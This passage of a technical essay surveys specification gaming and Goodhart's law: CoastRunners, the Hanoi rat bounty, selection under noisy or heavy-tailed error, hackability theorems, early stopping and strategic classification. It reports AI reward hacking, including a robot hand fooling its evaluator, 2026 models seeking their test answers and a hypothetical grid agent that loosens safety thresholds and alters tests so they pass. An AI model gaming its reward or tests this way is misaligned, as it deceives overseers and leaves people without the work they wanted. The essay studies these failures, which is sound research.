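# Specification gaming and how measurement design limits it

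## What specification gaming is and which properties of a measure matter

Specification gaming means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. AI systems do it when developers train or test them against an automatic score, and people do it when their pay, funding or legal standing depends on a number. Anyone who designs a measure can choose how much data it uses, how accurate the data are and how often the measure changes, but it isn't obvious which of these choices makes gaming harder.

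OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-cited case in which a program learned the boat-racing video game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and the researchers assumed that points would track progress well enough. Instead, the trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

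The human case comes from Hanoi in 1902. The historian Michael Vann pieced it together from French colonial archives and described it to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Plague was moving through Asian ports, rats had colonised the city's new sewers, and the authorities offered a few cents for every rat tail brought to a police station. The daily count climbed from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000. After three months officials discovered that residents were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed more. Smugglers were also bringing in rodents from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region. As a result, a genuine tail no longer meant one rat fewer in the sewers.

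Both stories have the same parts. The goal is what the designer of a measure wants, here a finished race or a city with fewer rats. The score is the number that stands in for the goal and earns the reward; many writers call it a proxy. The scored party is the person, organisation or AI system being scored. Optimisation pressure is how hard that party, or a selection process, pushes the score upward. Specification gaming is any way of raising the score that does not serve the goal. It is usually called reward hacking when an AI system games the signal that trains or tests it.

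Whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming depends largely on what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face. The researchers wanted it to stack the red block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with a move by AlphaGo that astonished human experts and helped the program win at Go. Both behaviours satisfied the specification in unexpected ways, and the paper concedes that no objective test separates the two kinds of solution. Identifying gaming requires knowing the goal independently of the score, which makes gaming awkward to study.

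### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart came to the problem as an adviser at the Bank of England. In 1970 he helped show that the quantity of money in Britain had a stable relationship to incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used that finding as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that within a couple of years the relationship broke down for broad money, the aggregate the Bank preferred to watch, but held for a narrower one. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to banks, which were now free to compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates and so increased the total. Other countries had similar trouble, and the relationship almost always broke down worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen.

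In a paper on this experience, given in Sydney in 1975 and reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. The entry adds that the people who set targets also want to show success, so when they notice the regulated party manipulating the result, they may ignore it.

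The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached the same idea independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with reaching it first. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

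These three claims differ. Goodhart's is about a relationship between quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and only his says that the activity gets worse along with the number. Hanoi fits Campbell's best, since the bounty rewarded residents for breeding rats. Campbell also wrote that corruption increases with use, whereas Strathern's version is all-or-nothing. Read literally, her sentence means that every target is already a bad measure, so a designer can do nothing to improve one. Campbell's wording at least allows that some measures resist corruption better than others under the same pressure.

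### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, complain that people have stretched these laws until their meaning is unclear. They define a Goodhart effect statistically, as what happens when optimisation destroys the relationship between a goal and its proxy. They count at least four mechanisms, which often operate together.

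Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy score. A college that admits the top one per cent on a single exam admits able students but also students who guessed well that morning, so the group will do somewhat worse on a resit. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this drop as unavoidable with any inexact score, and a simple formula gives its size.

In the extremal case, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate, so the link between measured wind and storm damage changes in the storms that matter. The cause can be that the world itself behaves differently at the extreme. The designer may also have fitted the score to too few observations or chosen too simple a formula, leaving an error too small to notice until selection magnified it. The CoastRunners boat is probably an example of the extremal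 case. Points and progress rise together for a player steering round the course, but training pushed the boat into a situation where they don't.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a score and the action breaks the link between the score and the goal. For example, a developer who chooses windmill sites from measured wind speeds can build so many windmills that the wind slows down. A cruder example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades to higher ones without improving what the pupils know.

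The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. They treat the story as only supposedly historical, but archives document a similar case, the Hanoi bounty. A reward isn't necessary, because a party that knows which number a regulator will look at can act in advance to influence it. An adversary can also exploit any of the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing conditions into the range where the gauge is inaccurate.

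Only this last mechanism requires anyone to game the measure; the others can spoil it even when everyone acts in good faith. This distinction is less clear in AI training, because training pushes the score upward whether or not the model has anything like an intention to exploit it.

### Two kinds of error and three properties of a measure

The gap between a score and its goal consists of random error, which averages out with more data, and a systematic gap, which remains no matter how much data there is because the score omits something or measures it incorrectly. For example, a pupil's lucky guesses average out over twenty exams, but if all twenty test only recall, the pupil's understanding stays unmeasured.

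*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which researchers searched electronic health records for the factors that best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were near the top of the list. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, which a patient acquires by having access to care, seeing a doctor and getting the right tests, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. More records of the same kind would have reinforced this error.

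In both opening cases, the problem was the choice of what to count, and random error played little part. CoastRunners counts its targets by rule, which leaves little room for random counting error. The Hanoi police received hundreds of thousands of tails, enough to make sampling error negligible.

Volume is the number of observations, comparisons or test items a score is based on. More volume should shrink random error but leave the systematic gap unchanged. However, when the score is itself learned from data, as many AI scores are, part of what looks like a systematic gap may come from having too few examples, and more data might close that part. Having too few examples is one of Manheim and Garrabrant's routes to the extremal effect. Whether the extra data come from the region where the gaming happens may matter a good deal.

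Accuracy is how closely each observation reflects the goal. Better accuracy could reduce either kind of error. A more careful examiner makes fewer slips, which lowers random error, and an examiner who reads the working as well as the final answer catches things the answer alone doesn't show. But a partial improvement may only shift the gaming to other methods. If the Hanoi police had demanded whole carcasses, nobody could have cut off a rat's tail for the bounty and released the rat to breed, but farmed and smuggled rats would still have earned the bounty.

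Update speed is how often someone takes the measure, or revises its scoring rule, relative to how fast the scored party adapts. Faster updating could limit how long a gap stays open to exploitation, which in Hanoi was about three months, but it does not obviously reduce either kind of error at any given moment. Taking the measure more often can also have the opposite effect from revising the rule more often. A rat farmer gets more paydays if officials pay more often under a fixed rule, but fewer if they review the rule more often. Frequent feedback may also teach the scored party the rule.

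If gaming mainly exploits the systematic gap, accuracy should matter most and volume least, while the importance of update speed should depend on who adapts faster. This is a guess based on the definitions, and the evidence could prove it wrong.

### How a grader trains an AI model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, such as a piece of code or a reply to a user, and a grader gives it a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. The grader may be a test suite that runs the code, a person, or another model. Because people are too slow to judge every output, developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, on people's comparisons of sample outputs. It learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions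 serve as the scores.

Krakovna and colleagues explain that developers train a reward model on human judgements because recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying one. But the judgements may be wrong. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the evaluator believe it had grasped the object. The reward model may also generalise badly from the judgements. Developers can collect more feedback to correct the model once the agent starts exploiting an inaccuracy, so how quickly they update it is a design choice.

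*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its AI a "Nerdy" persona. Outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher than similar outputs that didn't, so the trained models began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then used some of those outputs to fine-tune new models, which spread the habit further. The models need not have planned any of this, though in other cases from 2026 frontier models searched for the answers to their own tests.

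Thomas and Uminsky observe that training a model means optimising a number, so in machine learning the measure is a target from the start. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a score that worked well for one generation of models can fail for the next even if it hasn't changed.

### What theory, experiments and records can each show

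Two reward functions are unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises one ever lowers the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when a system can adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward whatever the system does. When the system is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it does not show how much damage a particular score will do in a particular workplace or training run.

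Controlled experiments can estimate how much a property of a measure affects gaming. A researcher varies one property, such as the number of human judgements behind a reward model, and holds the rest fixed, so that any difference in gaming has one likely cause. In laboratory work on AI, the researcher can also build the goal into the setup and observe it directly alongside the score. The setup is artificial, though, and a simulated goal may be simpler than anything people want. Experiments in real organisations avoid this problem, but the goal there is usually much harder to observe.

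Records from real institutions come from settings with real stakes, but they are the hardest to interpret because successful gaming looks like success in the recorded numbers. Vann's research began with a file of about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in Hanoi each day. The figures rose into the thousands and then fell to zero, and nothing in the file explained why. The figures alone were consistent with a campaign that had run out of rats to kill. Vann spent years working in other collections, in France and in Hanoi, to piece together what had happened.

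## Theory of selecting on an imperfect score

The simplest model is S = G + E, where S is a candidate's score, G is the goal, meaning what the candidate is really worth, and E is the error. A candidate can be a job applicant, a research proposal or one of many answers from an AI model. Someone picks the candidate with the highest score, and the question is how much that candidate is really worth. The model leaves out the possibility that those being scored change their behavior in response to the rule.

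### Normally distributed error

Suppose that G and E are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The best prediction of the goal is then some multiple b of the score. The right b leaves a remainder, G − bS, that has no correlation with S, which requires b = Cov(G, S) / Var(S). Because the error is independent of the goal, Cov(G, S) equals Var(G), and Var(S) equals Var(G) + Var(E). Jointly normal quantities with no correlation are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. This gives the formula:

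Expected goal at score s = s × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

If the score contains any error, the fraction is below one, so top scorers are, on average, worth less than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this shrinkage regressional Goodhart.

Suppose the goal has variance 1 and we select the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the error also has variance 1, the score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner scores about 4.6. By the formula, the winner's expected goal value is half that, about 2.3. If the error variance is only 0.25, the winner scores about 3.6 and its expected goal value is four-fifths of that, about 2.9. The more accurate measure selects a better winner even though the winning score is lower, so comparing the two measures by their winning scores would favor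 the wrong one.

A designer can cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25 by halving the typical error of each observation or by averaging four independent observations. The two methods are interchangeable here because all the error is random.

Selecting from more candidates also helps. With an error variance of 1, the highest-scoring of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Its score overstates its worth by about 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000, but it is worth more than that candidate.

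### Heavy-tailed error

That reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains. Fewer than 1 per cent of draws from a normal distribution that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. When extreme values are this rare, a very high score most likely combines a good candidate with a moderately lucky error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One enormous value is then more likely than two fairly large ones, so a very high score comes almost entirely from either the goal or the error, and usually from the error if the error has the heavier tail.

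El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into conditions for Goodhart's law. They take the top-scoring fraction of candidates and ask how score and goal correlate within that group as the fraction shrinks. Under the weak form of the law the correlation approaches zero, and further selection is useless. Under the strong form it turns negative, and further selection does harm. Which form holds depends on the tails, assuming that error and goal are independent:

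| Goal | Error | Result among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero extremely slowly (very weak form) |
| Bounded | Exponential | Correlation is zero past a threshold and the expected goal levels off (weak form) |
| Bounded | Power law | Correlation turns negative and the expected goal rises, then falls (strong form) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Correlation approaches one (no Goodhart effect) |
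| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Correlation turns negative (strong form) |

A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a value falls as a fixed power of its size. When errors follow a power law, the higher the threshold an error must exceed, the more it exceeds it by on average. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1, the error's density falls as the power 3.5, and only candidates who score at least 2 are selected. A worthless candidate needs an error of at least 2 and, if selected, scores 3.33 on average. A perfect candidate needs an error of at least 1 and, if selected, scores 2.67 on average. Among selected candidates, higher scores therefore tend to belong to worse candidates.

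El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. The limit depends on the correlation between score and goal across all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to every heavy-tailed case. When the goal also followed a power law, the strong effect in their example appeared only when selecting around one candidate in four million.

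If the error is independent of the goal, selection can't make the winner's expected goal value lower than the average candidate's, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear any threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected goal value returns to that average as the threshold rises, and they call this outcome catastrophic. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. One author replied that, for a developer, it means the model is no better after alignment than before.

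Kwa and colleagues also examine the penalty that developers usually apply when a language model trained against a reward model drifts from the original model. The drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get an arbitrarily high average reward by producing a hugely overrated output on rare occasions. Such rare changes incur almost no penalty, and performance on the goal need not improve at all. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty improves performance on the goal without limit. Bounding the reward also prevents the failure that heavy-tailed errors allow.

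When they sampled rewards from two open reward models, most of the distributions looked light-tailed. This is only indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed, since they observed the rewards and not the errors, and they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

Unhackability, described earlier, is a much stricter standard, which requires that raising the proxy never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) applies this standard to policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A pair of rewards that fails the standard is hackable.

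Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, that reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this kind of reversal can't happen, provided that cleaning each room is all-or-nothing.

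The second reward is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40 per cent of the time earns a reward of 0.4 but is worth 1.4.

The general reason is that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards and later steps count for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If two directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and a system that can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction can take that step. The only exceptions are a constant reward and a pair of rewards that rank every policy identically. Considering only policies that nearly maximise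 the proxy doesn't help, since there is still room among them for small steps in every direction.

This result does not apply to finite lists of policies. Their points have gaps between them, so a designer can rotate the reward's direction until two policies tie without reversing any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the points must not all lie on one line.

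This is less discouraging for accuracy than it first seems, because the definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Even an almost perfect proxy is hackable under it. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, used by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if maximising it does worse, by the true reward, than some reference policy.

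*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a proxy can be catastrophic however small its misspecification. The proof builds a proxy that differs from the true values only in a tiny region around the worst possible state. The paper notes that this proxy is not very natural and that the theorem does not show how likely training is to produce one.

### Why the true reward turns down

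In many training runs, the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall with the same geometry. The frequencies that a system can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Training moves roughly in whichever available direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, that is the proxy's own direction, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't go through, so it continues along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

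A walker wants to go east but has instructions to get as far north-east as possible. Every step takes the walker further east until a fence running north-north-west blocks the way. Following the fence still makes slow progress north-east, but every step now takes the walker further west.

The path changes direction again at each new face, and the proxy reward gained per unit of distance keeps falling. A downturn is therefore more likely as optimisation pressure increases, and less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small. This result is more useful for judging accuracy than the all-or-nothing definition, because a closer proxy lowers the risk even though it remains hackable.

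Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, to see how common downturns are. They randomly drew pairs of reward functions and blended them to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the runs. This rate depends on their choice of environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for any real system.

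Their remedy is to stop early. Suppose a designer knows that the true reward's direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle a to the proxy's direction is then at most a + θ from the true reward's direction. If that sum is below 90 degrees, the step can't lower the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop once the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the greatest possible rate. In the walker example, the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by 45 degrees, so the limit is 0.71 of that rate. Following the fence gains only 0.38, so the walker stops on reaching it.

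Early stopping prevented the downturn in every run, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule halts as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Calculating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments. If the designer underestimates θ, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A designer therefore needs to know how inaccurate the score is, because even an accurate score gives little guidance on when to stop if nobody has checked it.

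### Optimising over very many outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply before a highly capable system can safely maximise a fixed reward. They consider rewards based on outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

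One definition of catastrophe uses two uninformed systems as reference points. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward rearranges the world to do so, which is probably disastrous. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the levels of these two systems.

Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must carry about the true reward for the system to stay above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is one divided by the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any single outcome if it tried. The second factor arises because a safe outcome is useless if the system can't reach it, so the designer must in effect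 supply a long list of alternatives.

Several assumptions support the theorem:

- The designer fixes the reward before the system learns about its environment.
- The system then knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy exactly.
- Knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which are good.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one.

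The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because people's preferences carry over between similar cases. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into clusters with equal rewards. Marklund and colleagues argue that clustering barely lowers the requirement, but they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. If the clusters were broad enough for a capable system to reach almost any of them, the second factor would nearly vanish.

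The bound also depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, the term for maximising a random reward is 0.001, and no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million. The designer must then supply at least about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to do. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts because an outcome in their coding example is a full record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them.

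They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer supplies, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the uninformed policies aren't all equally good. Like early stopping, this approach limits the optimisation pressure instead of perfecting the score. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the reward would avoid the catastrophe.

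### What greater accuracy changes

With normal, independent error, the winner's expected worth equals the correlation between score and goal multiplied by the worth of the best candidate. Reducing random error always helps because it raises that correlation, but a systematic gap between score and goal limits the gain. Suppose a grader favours long answers, and length is unrelated to quality but adds a component with variance 1 to the score. If the random error also has variance 1, the answer chosen from 1,000 is worth about 1.9. Cutting the random error variance to 0.25 raises this to about 2.2, and removing it altogether gives 2.3. More data of the same kind cannot improve on that, but a grader that also ignored length would find an answer worth 3.24.

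If the unwanted component is negatively correlated with the goal, reducing random error can make the selected candidate worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal formula to errors that depend on the goal. The fraction becomes (Var(G) + Cov(G, E)) / (Var(G) + Var(E) + 2Cov(G, E)). The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, with a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 but is worth about −1.1, worse than a random pick. Adding independent noise with variance 2 would raise the winner's value slightly, to about −0.8, because the noise weakens the harmful selection.

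Rare large errors are a different problem because they can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a grader is perfect except that one candidate in 200, regardless of quality, triggers a fault that adds 10 points. The error variance is only about 0.5. If the error were normally distributed with that variance, the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have a true quality of about 2.6. With the fault, about five candidates receive the extra points and one of them almost always wins, so the winner's true quality is only about 1.1. Regrading every candidate wouldn't help if the same candidates triggered the fault each time.

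El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The score's error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Checking the mean and variance of the grader's error at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

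They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it shows them. The test for choosing among 100,000 versions of the algorithm gave the users' original tastes ten times too much weight. Test scores correlated with true performance at 0.8, which in the normal case would preserve four-fifths of the possible gain. But the version with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true performance of only 986, while the best version had a true performance of 56,539.

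Which candidates are measured more accurately can matter as much as how much accuracy improves. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a goal with variance 1 and independent normal error with variance 4. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates is then worth about 1.4, and stricter selection raises this figure without limit. If a more careful examiner removes the error for every candidate more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction, the winner is worth only about 0.4, even though no candidate is measured less accurately. This happens because mediocre candidates can still get a lucky error, while excellent ones no longer can. The comment gives zero as the limit of the winner's value as selection gets stricter, but the limit works out at 1, the top of the range where errors remain. To improve the choice, the examiner would have to measure the mediocre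 candidates more accurately as well.

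## Theory of scored parties who adapt, and of how fast the score is updated

The selection models treat the candidates as fixed, but people who know what earns a high score can change what they do, and the designer can revise the score in response. Making the score more accurate or revising it more often may then help or not, depending on what people can change and which side reacts faster.

### Rewarding only the task that is easy to measure

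*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication and drill the basic skills tested. In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a salary plus a bonus for each test point. Teachers enjoy some work for its own sake, so they do some of both tasks even without a bonus.

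Test error makes the bonus partly a matter of luck. Most people dislike unpredictable pay, so the school has to compensate teachers for the risk, which makes a large bonus on a noisy test expensive. Suppose that a teacher with no bonus puts one unit of effort into each task and finds larger departures from that increasingly costly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then becomes:

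Best bonus = (v₁ − kv₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, σ² is the variance of the test error, and r is the teacher's dislike of risk. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other.

Let both values be 1 and k be 0.5. With a noisy test, for which rσ² is 4, the best bonus is 0.125, and the teacher puts 1.17 units of effort into basic skills and 0.92 into higher-order thinking. With an error-free test, the best bonus is 0.5, and the efforts become 1.67 and 0.67. The best bonus is four times as large with the better test, and the larger bonus reduces the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking, which no test measures.

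A school that knows these values still gains overall from the better test, since it could have kept the old bonus. But a school that overlooks the unmeasured task can lose from it. Suppose higher-order thinking is worth 3 per unit, but the school sets the bonus as if it were worth nothing. With no bonus, the teaching would be worth 4 in total. With the noisy test, the school offers a bonus of 0.25, and the total is 3.83. With the error-free test, it offers 1, and the total falls to 3.33. The noise limited the damage by discouraging the school from offering a large bonus.

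If the school in this example used the correct values, the formula would give a negative bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a penalty on high scores achieves nothing if teachers can freely lower the scores. The school should then pay no bonus, however accurate the test is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about home remodelling. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. In the model, the contractor is happy to work up to a point and doesn't mind which task the effort goes to, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the effort to punctuality. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, a fixed fee is best. They think this explains why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and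 monitor quality. When the tasks can be separated, in the model it is better to give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else.

### Publishing a rule that people can respond to

Models of strategic classification usually treat the scored party's response as pure gaming, whereas the teacher who chases a bonus at least teaches basic skills. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for sorting cases into two classes, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can alter the features it uses, though doing so reduces the Contestant's payoff. The Jury wants its decisions to match the true classes, and it chooses the rule knowing that the Contestant will respond with whatever change gives the highest net payoff. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

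Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people whose natural credit score, before any gaming, is above 600. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to obtain by tricks such as opening accounts. If the bank sets the cut-off at 600, applicants with natural scores between 550 and 600 will pay to reach it and get loans. If it sets the cut-off at 650, only people with natural scores above 600 will get loans, as the bank intended, but those between 600 and 650 must spend up to $1,000 each on gaming to qualify.

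In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) call the average cost to qualified applicants the social burden. They prove that a designer who assumes applicants are perfectly informed and calculating will choose a rule with the highest social burden of any in a broad class of assumptions about behaviour. The designer also has to know the cost of gaming, which researchers have since tried to estimate in a field experiment in Kenya. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, even when costs are known.

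People don't seem to respond as exactly as the model assumes. If they did, scores would bunch just above every important cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores from 2003, which show no visible jump at 620, the minimum lenders then commonly required for their best rates. Yelp restaurant ratings don't bunch where the site rounds up to the next half star either. New York exam scores did bunch above the pass mark, but only because teachers adjusted marks while grading, and the bunching disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule.

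### Unequal ability to game

In the bank example, applicants waste money on gaming, but the bank loses no information because every applicant pays the same price per point. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in their natural action, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how easily they can game. A high score can then come from a high natural action or from skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

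Their later work, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), asks what a designer should do about this. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites by what it can read on them, while some site owners are much better than others at search engine optimisation. The observed score is:

Observed score = natural score + m × w × gaming ability

Here w is the weight the designer multiplies the observed score by to estimate the natural score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate.

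Suppose natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and m is 1. Before anyone games, the observed score equals the natural score, so a weight of 1 looks right. Once the designer adopts that weight, half the variance in observed scores comes from gaming ability. The average squared error of the estimates is then 1, the same as if the designer treated every site as average. More observations of each site would not help, because an owner who is good at gaming inflates the score every time.

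A designer who refits the weight to the new data gets 0.5. People then game less, so the next refit gives 0.8, and the process eventually settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the designer would do better by committing to a lower weight, here 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Cutting the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the scores more informative, while the error added by underusing them is negligible at first. Refitting to the data produced at a weight of 0.59 would give 0.74, so the designer must keep the weight at 0.59 instead of refitting.

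The gain from commitment is small in this example, but it can be large when the worst sites are also the best at gaming. In an extreme case, commitment gives an almost perfect rule where refitting gives an almost worthless one. However, not every designer can commit, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses out to rivals that use it fully. The advice can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in their courses.

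### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study refitting in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The designer fits a model, uses it, lets people respond, collects the new data and fits again. A model is stable if refitting it to the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

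Retraining is certain to settle at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

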